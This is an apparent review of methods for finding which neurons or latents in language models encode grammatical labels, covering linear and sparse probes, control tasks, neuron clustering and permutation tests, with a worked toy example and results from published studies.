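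The new score was much less sensitive to the choice of component. The experiments above used the gate, the first of the two factors that a gated neuron multiplies. The product of the two factors is positive about half the time in every language, so the entropy score has almost no difference between languages to measure. Using the product instead of the gate reduced the selectivity of the entropy-based methods by 74% to 90% and that of the overlap method by 29% to 37%.

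The same argument applies to nouns and other words as to English and French. The noun neuron is active on 22.5% of nouns and 0.6% of other words. If we distinguish only active from inactive, the two distributions overlap by 0.006 + 0.775, or 0.78, so for most words the neuron's activation does not help tell whether the word is a noun.

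## Decoding labels from groups of neurons

A neuron that is active on 22.5% of nouns and 0.6% of other words is little help with most words. But four such neurons, each active on different nouns, would together be active on 90% of nouns and at most 2.5% of other words. A probe can add neurons' activations together, and it can also subtract one neuron's activation from another's. Subtraction makes probes more powerful, but it also means that a neuron unrelated to the label can improve the predictions.

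### A neuron that helps without carrying the label

Suppose that a label y is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for other words, and that both are equally common. Neuron A's activation is y + n, where n is noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Neuron B's activation is n alone. In a real language model n would not be random. It would be some other information that affects both neurons, such as the word's position in the sentence. Four words might look like this:

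| Label y | Noise n | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Guessing "plural" whenever A is positive gives the correct answer for a plural unless n is below −1, which is a third of a standard deviation below average. With normally distributed noise, the guess is correct 63% of the time. B has the same range of activations on plurals as on everything else, so guessing from B alone is no better than chance. But A − B is exactly y, so a probe that uses both neurons is 100% accurate.

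Scoring the neurons one at a time would miss this. A has a mean difference of 2, which is modest next to the noise, and B has a mean difference of 0. A linear probe easily finds the combination, giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. But ranking neurons by the size of their weights would then make B seem as much a plural neuron as A.

Neuroscientists met this problem when they began to train classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish backward models from forward models. A backward model calculates the mental state from the recorded signals, as a probe calculates a label from activations. A forward model describes how the signals depend on the mental state. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs a forward model, because the surgeon has to know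 where a function originates. A backward model is enough for a device that reads a paralysed patient's answers, because the device only has to get the answers right. The model may well do this by giving weight to a channel that contains only noise, because subtracting that channel removes noise from another.

Haufe and colleagues also propose a way to convert the weights of a backward model into those of a forward one. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the conversion to brain recordings, gives the formula

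a = Σ w / σ²,

where w is the list of weights, Σ the table of variances and covariances of the inputs, and σ² the variance of the decoded quantity. In the example, A has a variance of 10, B has a variance of 9, their covariance is 9, and σ² is 1. The converted values are therefore 10 − 9 = 1 for A and 9 − 9 = 0 for B, so B loses the credit it should not have had.

Because this probe's output equals the label, the converted values are just half the mean differences of 2 and 0. They again score neurons one at a time, so they no longer show that B helps. The network itself may also subtract B from A in a later layer, in which case B does play a part in handling plurals. We can't tell from either set of numbers whether this happens, since neither comes from changing B's activation.

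### The elastic-net probe

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) used a probe's weights to rank neurons in LSTMs, some trained to translate and some to predict the next word. Each neuron was one position in a network's hidden states, and the translation models had about 2,000 of them. Automatic taggers produced the part-of-speech tags, so the probe learned to imitate a tagger, including its mistakes.

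The probe is linear, like those of Hupkes and colleagues, but it has one weight θ for every pair of neuron and label and turns each label's weighted sum into a probability. Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct label of word i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ².

The first sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The other two penalize large weights, with strengths λ₁ and λ₂, and together are known as an elastic net.

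The penalties treat correlated neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The first penalty is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1. If one has slightly larger activations, it needs slightly less weight for the same effect, so this penalty tends to give it all the weight. The second penalty is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight, but only 2 if they share it equally. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to find both single specialised neurons and groups that work together, so they used both penalties at a strength of 0.00001. This barely lowered accuracy on English parts of speech, from 94.0% to 93.4%.

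To rank the neurons, the procedure first sorts them by the absolute size of their weights for each label. If four neurons have weights of 4, −3, 2 and 1 for "noun", the first accounts for 40% of the total absolute weight and the first two for 70%. The procedure starts with a small percentage and, for each label, adds the top neurons needed to reach it to the list. It then raises the percentage step by step, so neurons that are very important for at least one label come first.

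Besides the problem with neuron B, this kind of ranking depends on choices that have little to do with a neuron's role. If ten neurons are near copies, the second penalty gives each about a tenth of the weight, so all ten may rank below a less informative neuron. A neuron whose activations are ten times larger also needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect.

### A good ranking does not mean that the other neurons are empty

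Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. First they kept the trained probe and set all but some of the neurons to zero in its input. Then they trained a new probe on the remaining neurons alone. For English parts of speech and a translation model, the accuracies were:

| Neurons kept | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
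| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The original probe performs far better with the top neurons than with the bottom ones, but this mostly confirms that the bottom neurons had small weights. The new probe is a better test of what they contain. It still tagged about four in five words correctly using the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons, so the top neurons are not the only ones that can support good predictions.

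Averaged over four tasks, a new probe trained on the top 10% of neurons beat one trained on the bottom 10% by 25.5 percentage points in the models that predict the next word, but by only 12.8 in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely. They concede that the architectures also differed, since the translation models read each sentence in both directions.

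All these accuracies look less impressive when compared with a simple table that gives each word its most frequent tag. The table was right 91.6% of the time on English parts of speech, only 1.9 points below the translation model's probe. On French morphology, it scored 89.5% and the translation model's probe 88.0%, which Dalvi and colleagues do not mention when they list the exceptions. The probes had a clearer lead on semantic tags, where the translation model's probe scored 90.1% and the table 84.2%. So a probe can do quite well on many of these tasks by identifying the word and giving it its usual tag.

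### Closed and open word classes

Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many neurons made up the first 25% of the weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes that a language keeps adding words to, needed several dozen. Closed classes, which have a short, fixed list of members, needed fewer. Question adverbs such as "where", German postpositions and the full stop at the end of a sentence each needed fewer than ten, and months of the year only a couple.

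Neurons that seem dedicated to closed classes may just be word detectors, like the one for "the". Rare labels may also seem to be concentrated in fewer neurons than they are. The loss sums errors over words, so a label with few examples contributes little to it, while the penalty on each weight is the same for all labels. The probe will therefore reduce the weights for rare labels first.

The top neurons often looked sensible when Dalvi and colleagues inspected them. One neuron was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense ones such as "misappropriated", so a list of its highest activations would show only the present tense. The ten words that most activated the months neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential".

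Dalvi and colleagues' second ranking used no labels. They trained three versions of each model on different parts of the data and scored every neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another version. They reasoned that separately trained networks would all develop the most important neurons. In the translation models, setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by half a point.

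In an English–French model, removing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech or semantic ranking did less damage than removing them in this label-free order. So the neurons that best predict a word's tag are not the ones translation depends on most. Removing them did more damage than removing the neurons at the bottom of the label-free ranking, but this is a weak comparison because those neurons would be expected to matter least. The label-free ranking also includes linguistic neurons. Several near its top tracked a word's position in the sentence, and the probe for position had identified the same ones.

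### How many neurons a task needs

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the elastic-net probe to BERT, XLNet, the LSTM-based ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. They joined the outputs of all layers, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons for BERT. They then trained probes on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2%, the top 3% and so on, until accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the probe trained on all neurons.

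The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases) and CCG supertagging, which gives each word a detailed label for its role in the sentence structure. The table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns come from the original probe with 80% of the neurons set to zero.

| Task | Neurons needed | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with those needed | Top 20% kept | Random 20% kept |
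|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 90.2% | 28.5% |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 75.1% | 71.1% |

Tasks that depend more on sentence structure needed more neurons. For CCG supertags, the transformer version of ELMo needed 2,365 of its 7,168 neurons (33%). Allowing a larger drop in accuracy reduces the number needed. With an allowed drop of about two points instead of half a point, BERT needed 250 neurons for parts of speech and about 700 for supertags.

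The random neurons are the most useful comparison. On parts of speech they are far behind the top neurons, so the ranking matters. On supertags they are only four points behind, and in the transformer version of ELMo even the bottom 20% came within about four points of the top 20%. A neuron's rank means rather little for such a task. Durrani and colleagues also report the bottom neurons for every task, but the gap between the top and bottom 20% is partly a product of their search for λ₁ and λ₂, which deliberately favoured values that separate those two groups.

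The figure of 400 is for the whole set of part-of-speech tags. The number again varied by tag. Interjections and the word "to" used fewer neurons than plural proper nouns in all four models. XLNet used fewer neurons per label than the other models but about the same number in total, which suggests that its labels shared fewer neurons.

Durrani and colleagues also found that the neurons chosen for parts of speech tended to be in lower layers and those for supertags in higher ones, except in BERT, where they were spread over the whole network. The exact locations are uncertain, though. Each layer of a transformer adds to the previous layer's output, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and the penalties help determine which layer gets the weight.

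### The Gaussian probe

Testing every set of neurons and keeping the one that predicts best would be better than ranking neurons by weight, but there are far too many sets. Greedy selection reduces the number by first finding the best single neuron, then the neuron that most improves prediction when added to it, then the best third neuron, and so on. Even so, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 outputs takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 probes, or about 37,000 for a single grammatical attribute.

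Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of an attribute, such as past or present tense, they assume that the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in as many dimensions as there are neurons. They estimate its mean μ_v and its covariances Σ_v. If C is any set of neurons and h_C their activations on a word, the probability of v is

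p(v | h_C) = p(v) N(h_C; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h_C; μ_u, Σ_u),

where N is the Gaussian density, the sum runs over all values u, and only the entries of μ and Σ for neurons in C enter the calculation. This is the advantage of the Gaussian. To get the distribution for a smaller set of neurons, one just deletes the rows and columns of the others, with no new training. The greedy search can then compare sets quickly by how much probability they give to the correct values on held-out text.

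Because the probe includes covariances, it can use pairs such as A and B. The search would choose A, which alone is right 63% of the time, and then B, which raises accuracy to 100%. But with ten times as much noise, A alone would be right only 51% of the time, so the search would probably start with other neurons and might never choose A.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and the word vectors of fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They measured the share of the uncertainty about an attribute that the chosen neurons remove,

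[H(V) − H(V | h_C)] / H(V),

where H(V) is the entropy of the attribute and H(V | h_C) the entropy that remains once the activations are known. This is more informative than accuracy. In Latin, for example, the probe was right more than 65% of the time on average, but so was a guess at the most common value, and the share of uncertainty removed was close to zero.

The best two fastText neurons removed on average 31% of the uncertainty, about twice as much as the best two in BERT. Adding more neurons helped little beyond roughly 10 in fastText and 35 in BERT. Two fastText neurons sometimes provided half as much information as 50, though this was not typical. With 50 neurons, fastText's lead shrank to about five percentage points, and it was ahead on most attributes apart from animacy, gender and number.

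A system that ignores context can do this well only if most of the information is in the word itself. FastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters, so a neuron that separates past from present tense may be responding to the ending -ed. The results also provide little evidence about closed classes, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues left out attribute values with fewer than 100 different words, which removed mostly function words.

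The method can also overlook neurons whose activations are not bell-shaped. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had to assume a different distribution to find two fastText neurons that were informative about number in Portuguese but that the Gaussian probe had not favoured. The measured information is therefore a lower bound on the information the neurons carry. In some cases the estimate fell as the search added neurons, which true information cannot do, so the researchers report the best value reached by any smaller set.

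*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduces a later method that does not use the Gaussian. During training, it randomly switches each neuron's input to the probe on or off, so one set of weights must work for many combinations of neurons. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) studies grammar in multilingual models using a version of this method in which each neuron has its own learned probability of being switched on.

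### Probes limited to k neurons

The neurons in all these studies were positions in word vectors, hidden states or layer outputs. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead looked inside the feed-forward blocks of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used more than 100 labels, including 16 parts of speech, 29 grammatical relations and 22 morphological features such as verb tense.

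A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons with the largest mean differences. For larger k, they train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, and retrain, repeating this from 256 neurons down to one. For small k, they use an algorithm that finds a provably optimal set. In both cases, they fit a new probe to the chosen neurons and test it on held-out text. Their main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A neuron with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.225 has an F1 of 0.36.

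The proof of optimality covers only the neurons kept in the first step. Neuron B has a mean difference of zero, so it would almost certainly be dropped. The method therefore avoids wrongly crediting B, but it also cannot find that A and B together predict the label perfectly.

Limiting the number of neurons a probe can use makes it less able to learn the task by itself, and makes the result easier to follow up because there are only a few neurons to examine. Two neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined in the largest model only loosely fit grammatical categories. One was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles used like adjectives, so it had high recall but low precision for "passive verb". Another was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or certain plural verbs, so it had high precision but low recall for "verb".

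A high score can mislead if the test contains too few examples of other text that activates the neuron. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for distinguishing titles of scientific papers from random other words. But in the full text, titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which are so rare among random words that they barely affected the score.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with two-word expressions. They looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other combinations, and did the same for 20 other expressions. Many single neurons separated the cases almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to various unrelated phrases. Three of the "social security" neurons had few of these unrelated phrases in common, so the sum of their activations was high for "social security"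 and lower for nearly everything else. Elhage and colleagues had produced this kind of superposition in small networks, and Gurnee and colleagues believe this is the first example from a full-size language model.

If a probe predicts a label badly from one neuron but well from several, the label may be in superposition, or it may just be a broad category. The label "athlete", for example, could correspond to separate neurons for football, baseball and hockey, each with a clear role. A researcher can check for this, because only one of those neurons should be active for any given athlete. The check does not work for labels that combine several properties, such as "living female footballer", because all the relevant neurons would be active together.

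Gurnee and colleagues also found that the best single neurons predicted the two-word expressions better than the best random mixtures of neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found no such advantage in the outputs of BERT's last layer, though they tested whether readers saw a pattern rather than measuring prediction. Both results fit Elhage and colleagues' reason for looking inside the feed-forward blocks.

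Particular prefixes and suffixes had no small set of neurons that identified them, although probes with many neurons could. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are unnecessary because a word's representation already contains its spelling before it reaches the first block. The number of neurons needed to identify parts of speech changed little with model size, while programming languages and facts about people tended to need fewer neurons in larger models. However, all seven models come from one family, and the counts of 400 and 35 come from even older systems, so these figures should not be taken as estimates for current models.

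### Checking that the probe has not learned the task itself

A probe should at least be tested on held-out text. This test catches a probe that has memorised individual sentences, but not one that has memorised words, because most of the words in the held-out text also occur in the training text. If the probe can recognise "dogs" from the activations and has learned that "dogs" is a plural noun, it will label "dogs" correctly in every new sentence. This was less of a problem in Hupkes and colleagues' work on arithmetic, because the correct value depends on the whole expression so far.

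Running the same probe on an untrained network is one way to measure how well it can do by recognizing words alone. The untrained network's weights are random, so it has learned nothing about grammar, but it still produces a distinctive set of activations for each word, and a probe can learn to tag these. The probe's improvement on the trained network is the important result. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that Zhang and Bowman had found it easier to tell trained and random networks apart when the probe had less labelled text to learn from. With less text, the probe is trained on fewer words and has to rely more on rules.

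Hewitt and Liang's own solution is the control task. It keeps the network and the words but replaces the labels with meaningless ones. For each word v in the vocabulary, they draw a random tag C(v), using the same proportions of tags as in the real task. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the context:

f_control(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T).

"Dogs" might always be a preposition and "run" always a determiner. No rule of grammar can help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

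accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn random tags nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be because words are easier to recognise there.

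Durrani and colleagues used control tasks to check their selected neurons. The part-of-speech probe's selectivity rose from 14.5 with all of BERT's neurons to 31.7 with the top 400, because accuracy on random tags fell from about 82% to 64% while accuracy on real tags hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the selection works. But any 400 neurons would give the probe fewer weights to memorise with, so the fair comparison would be with the selectivity of 400 random neurons, which they do not report.

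Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe for the task only memorises. High selectivity therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but doesn't show whether the probe itself has learned how context affects the tag.

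It is also not entirely clear what accuracy on a control task measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains the tags from the language model itself through a learned prompt. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network's representations can help even when the tags are random. If the representations make words easy to tell apart, any labelling of words becomes easy to learn. Low selectivity may then be due to the network as much as to the probe.

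Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that reaches high accuracy only with a lot of effort needs more bits. They argue that this measure makes it unnecessary to tune a probe until it is selective.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags by giving each word a random tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to check whether probes rely on position. Its probes predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning will help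 the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the position. One control gives every position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The labels are not linguistic, but the same design would suit a probe for grammatical subjects, which in English tend to come early in the sentence.

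Neurons A and B would pass all of these tests. Their probe is perfect on held-out text, a probe on two random neurons would do much worse, and with random tags their probe would score close to chance. The controls can show that the label is present in the network's activations and does not come from the probe itself, but they do not show which neurons encode it. B would keep a weight as large as A's throughout.

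## Clustering neurons first and matching the clusters to labels

With a probe, researchers start from a label and look for neurons that predict it. They can instead group neurons that behave alike and then check whether any cluster corresponds to a label. This avoids some of the problems of reading neurons by eye, but researchers may be tempted to give every neuron the label of its cluster. That would be a mistake for neurons A and B, whose difference predicted plurals perfectly. Their activations have a correlation of 0.95, so nearly any clustering method would put them together, although only A carries information about plurals.

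### From activations to labelled clusters

The researcher records every neuron's activation on every word and measures how similar each pair of neurons is, usually by the correlation r of their activations. The distance between two neurons is then 1 − |r|. Because of the absolute value, neurons whose activations always change in opposite directions also count as close.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the closest pair is further apart than a chosen threshold. Suppose neurons P and Q have a correlation of 0.9, P and R of −0.8, and Q and R of −0.7. If distance is one minus the absolute correlation, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so P and Q merge first. R's average distance from the pair is then 0.25, so it joins them if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.2.

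The researcher uses labels only after clustering the neurons. For each word of new text, they combine a cluster's activations into one number, for instance by averaging them after reversing the sign for neurons like R. They can then score that number against the tags as they would a single neuron's activation.

Sajjad and colleagues list clustering as a method that needs no labels but needs a person to interpret the result. Matching clusters to labels replaces that person and is better controlled than a reading by eye. The researcher fixes the clusters before seeing any label, so nobody can leave out a neuron that doesn't fit to make the pattern clearer. The researcher then tests every cluster and counts those that match no label as failures. If 30 of 800 clusters match a tag, the researcher reports both numbers, whereas someone who browses neurons may publish only the 30 that fit.

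The researcher still has to choose a similarity measure, a number of clusters and a rule for what counts as a match, and each choice can change the outcome. With r instead of |r|, R would never join P and Q. The matching rule matters just as much for a cluster of A and B. Guessing "plural" whenever their average is positive is right only 57% of the time, worse than A alone, but a probe on both neurons is right every time. Someone who tries many settings and reports the best one loses much of the method's advantage over reading by eye. Making the choices on one part of the labelled text and running the test on another is safer. Multiple testing is as much of a problem as with single neurons, since 800 clusters and 40 tags make 32,000 tests.

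### Shuffling neurons between clusters

A permutation test checks whether a match depends on the clustering. It keeps the number and sizes of the clusters but randomly reassigns the neurons to them many times. The p-value is the share of these random assignments that produce a match at least as good as the real one.

Take 12 neurons in three clusters of four, and suppose the researcher has already scored each neuron against three labels on new text:

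| Label | Neurons related to it | Most in one real cluster | Shuffles that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Plural | 4 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 20% |
| Past tense | 4 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 0.6% |

Any division of the 12 neurons into three clusters of four produces at least one cluster in which all four neurons are related to nouns, because only two neurons are unrelated to nouns and they can be in at most two clusters. The plural cluster could also easily arise by chance. There are 495 ways to choose four neurons out of 12, and 33 of them include at least three of the four plural neurons. Only one of the three clusters can include that many, so the probability that one does is 3 × 33/495, or 20%. Only the past-tense cluster would be unlikely to arise by chance, with a probability of 3 × 1/495, or about 0.6%.

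A low p-value is still not enough to show that a cluster's label is correct. Neurons that are near copies of each other get nearly the same score on any label, so if one is related to the label, the others will be too. Shuffling separates the copies, which makes the real clusters look better than the shuffled ones. "Words ending in s" would therefore pass as easily as "plural noun". If each cluster falls mostly within one layer, neurons should be shuffled only within their own layer. Otherwise, a cluster could pass merely because its layer contains more information about grammar than the others.

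### Redundant neurons in BERT

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) clustered neurons to find out how many a classifier could do without. They applied the procedure above to the 9,984 layer outputs of BERT, with 1 − |r| as the distance. They kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained a new classifier on those alone. They did this for four tasks that label words and seven that classify or compare sentences. For each sentence task, they used a version of BERT trained further on that task.

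| Threshold | Neurons kept for part of speech | Accuracy on part of speech | Neurons kept, average of 11 tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 9,984 | 95.7% | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 2,556 | 96.2% | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.7 | 792 | 96.2% | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 443 | 95.6% | 659 | 72.5% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifiers did about as well with 1,488 neurons as with all of them, and Dalvi and colleagues conclude that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant. They report 92% for XLNet, but that figure seems to average only the four word-labelling tasks. Over all 11 tasks, their XLNet counts also come to about 85%.

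The study found that a classifier doesn't need the discarded neurons. "Redundant" overstates this by suggesting that they are copies. A threshold of 0.7 lets neurons share a cluster when their average correlation is only 0.3, and a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 to another accounts for just 9% of its variation. The study also uses "redundant" more broadly for any neurons that a particular task doesn't need, including those unrelated to the task. In that sense, at least 92% of the neurons are redundant for any one task.

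Some of the redundancy probably comes from the transformer architecture. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a position in one layer will tend to correlate with the same position in the next, and many clusters may collect one position from all 13 sets of outputs. That would help explain why the cluster counts are close to 768, the width of one layer. There are 792 clusters for part of speech, and at a threshold of 0.8 there are 764 for BERT and 773 for XLNet. Dalvi and colleagues describe the make-up of the clusters only at a threshold of 0.3, where about 95% of them stayed within one layer or its neighbours. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

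A comparison with 792 neurons chosen at random would have helped too. The 768 outputs of BERT's sixth layer alone reached 96.3% on part of speech, so a good score with about 800 neurons doesn't show that clustering is a good way to choose them.

Dalvi and colleagues did not match any cluster to a label. They printed one cluster's activations on two sentences, where its neurons behaved similarly but not identically, and otherwise used the clusters only to discard neurons. Still, neurons overlap so much that it would be rather arbitrary to call the one a probe weights most heavily for nouns "the noun neuron".

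### Clusters described by eye

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, clustered neurons and words together. For every word w, they averaged how much each neuron's value changed when the network read that word:

response of neuron i to w = average of (value after w − value before w).

This gives a table with a row for each word and a column for each neuron. Their method, spectral co-clustering, divides the rows and columns at the same time, pairing each cluster of neurons with a cluster of words. The user sets the number of clusters.

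They tried it with ten clusters on a language model with 200 memory cells in its last layer. One group of words contained "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. An expert, one of the paper's authors, then coloured each word by its most frequent part of speech and concluded that the network distinguished many nouns and prepositions from other words.

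Ming and colleagues described the word clusters but did not count how many words in each had the same tag, or compare that count with a random grouping. Their method also matches every cluster of neurons to a cluster of words, however weak the connection. It uses only one average response per word, which would hide a neuron's different responses to "run" as a verb and "run" as a noun.

In a second example, on restaurant reviews, the expert expected positive and negative words, so asked for two clusters. The words fell into those two groups, but "bad" and "worst" were missing. The expert found that the training data contained three times as many positive reviews as negative ones. Training on balanced data raised test accuracy from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared. So a description can help find a fault even when it doesn't establish the role of any neuron.

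Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers, and their groups came from a picture. They used UMAP, a method that places neurons with similar responses near each other on a plane, to draw a map of all 17,280 neurons in each network. Then they coloured the map in different ways. One was by activation on a single image, and another was by selectivity,

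(μ_max − μ_else) / (μ_max + μ_else),

where μ_max is a neuron's average activation on its favourite class of images and μ_else its average on the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on trousers and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Patches of colour appeared under both measures, but in different places. The neurons most selective for trousers were not necessarily the most active on a picture of trousers. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a neuron's role. They identified the patches by eye, without a clustering algorithm to set the borders, and did not test whether a patch matched a class better than a random group of neurons would. Because the patches differed between measures, there is good reason to choose the measure before looking at the labels.

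### Clustering words says nothing about single neurons

Recorded activations form a table with a row for each word and a column for each neuron. The methods above group columns, though Ming and colleagues group rows as well. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) groups rows, putting together words that produce similar activations across the model's neurons. It then examines what the words in each group have in common, for example that they are all plural nouns.

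Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested how well clusters of this kind match known categories. They trained recurrent networks on simple artificial languages for which they knew exactly what a reader has to remember. For example, to accept only strings with an even number of a's, a reader has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. In most cases, clusters of the networks' hidden states corresponded well to these known categories.

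The number of clusters can differ from the number of labels. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand, and these formed a separate cluster for each combination of condition and latest letter. Two conditions and two letters therefore gave four clusters for two labels. Under a rule that allowed only one cluster per label, half of these clusters would have counted as failures.

Even a perfect match between clusters of words and labels does not determine the neurons' roles. Rotating the whole space of activations changes what every neuron responds to but keeps all the distances between words the same. A clustering based on those distances would therefore find the same groups of words, though clusters of neurons would generally change.

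### A model whose neurons have positions

The neurons in a layer normally have no spatial arrangement. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave them one, because in the brain neighbouring cells often respond alike. They built a language model similar to GPT-2 Small and placed the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward component on a 28 × 28 grid. Besides predicting the next word, the model had to keep this quantity small for each grid:

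½ × (1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists the correlations between pairs of neurons and d lists one divided by their distances. It is smallest when close neighbours have the most similar activations. Training therefore does part of the clustering, and without any linguistic labels.

Rathi and colleagues then compared each neuron's activations on nouns and verbs from a brain-imaging study. Neurons that preferred nouns formed patches, as did those that preferred verbs. They measured this with Moran's I, which is close to 1 if neighbours have similar preferences and close to 0 if they are scattered at random. It was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the same model trained without the spatial term. To imitate a brain scanner, they also blurred the activations across neighbouring neurons before comparing nouns with verbs, which raised the values to 0.81 and 0.60. Blurring makes neighbours more alike in any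 model, so the unblurred figures are the fairer comparison.

Rathi and colleagues drew the noun–verb map from labelled words, so the patches show up because of the labels. They tested whether the map was patchy, not whether the patches detect nouns well. Neighbouring neurons with similar activations will have similar preferences on almost any contrast, even one that hardly affects any of them. For example, in Topoformer-BERT, another model with a spatial arrangement, Moran's I for nouns and verbs was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but only about 11% of the neurons distinguished the two significantly.

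The label also seems too broad. With a second set of words, Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete nouns and verbs but only 0.23 for abstract ones, which suggests that the patches distinguish things from actions more than nouns from verbs. Rathi and colleagues point out that this difference between concrete and abstract words resembles findings from the brain. Because the spatial term produced the patches, they are no reason to expect noun and verb clusters in an ordinary language model.

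### Matching groups of latents to parts of speech

Much recent work studies latents instead of neurons. Researchers obtain them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a language model's activations. The autoencoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and learns to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero numbers. Each number in the longer list is a latent. Researchers hope that a latent will respond to one thing, since a neuron often responds to several.

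In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that correspond to 17 part-of-speech tags. They used a layer near the end of Llama 3 8B, where an autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 latents. For each tag, they trained a probe, ranked the latents by probe weight, and kept just enough of the top-ranked ones that at least one was active on 95% of the words with that tag.

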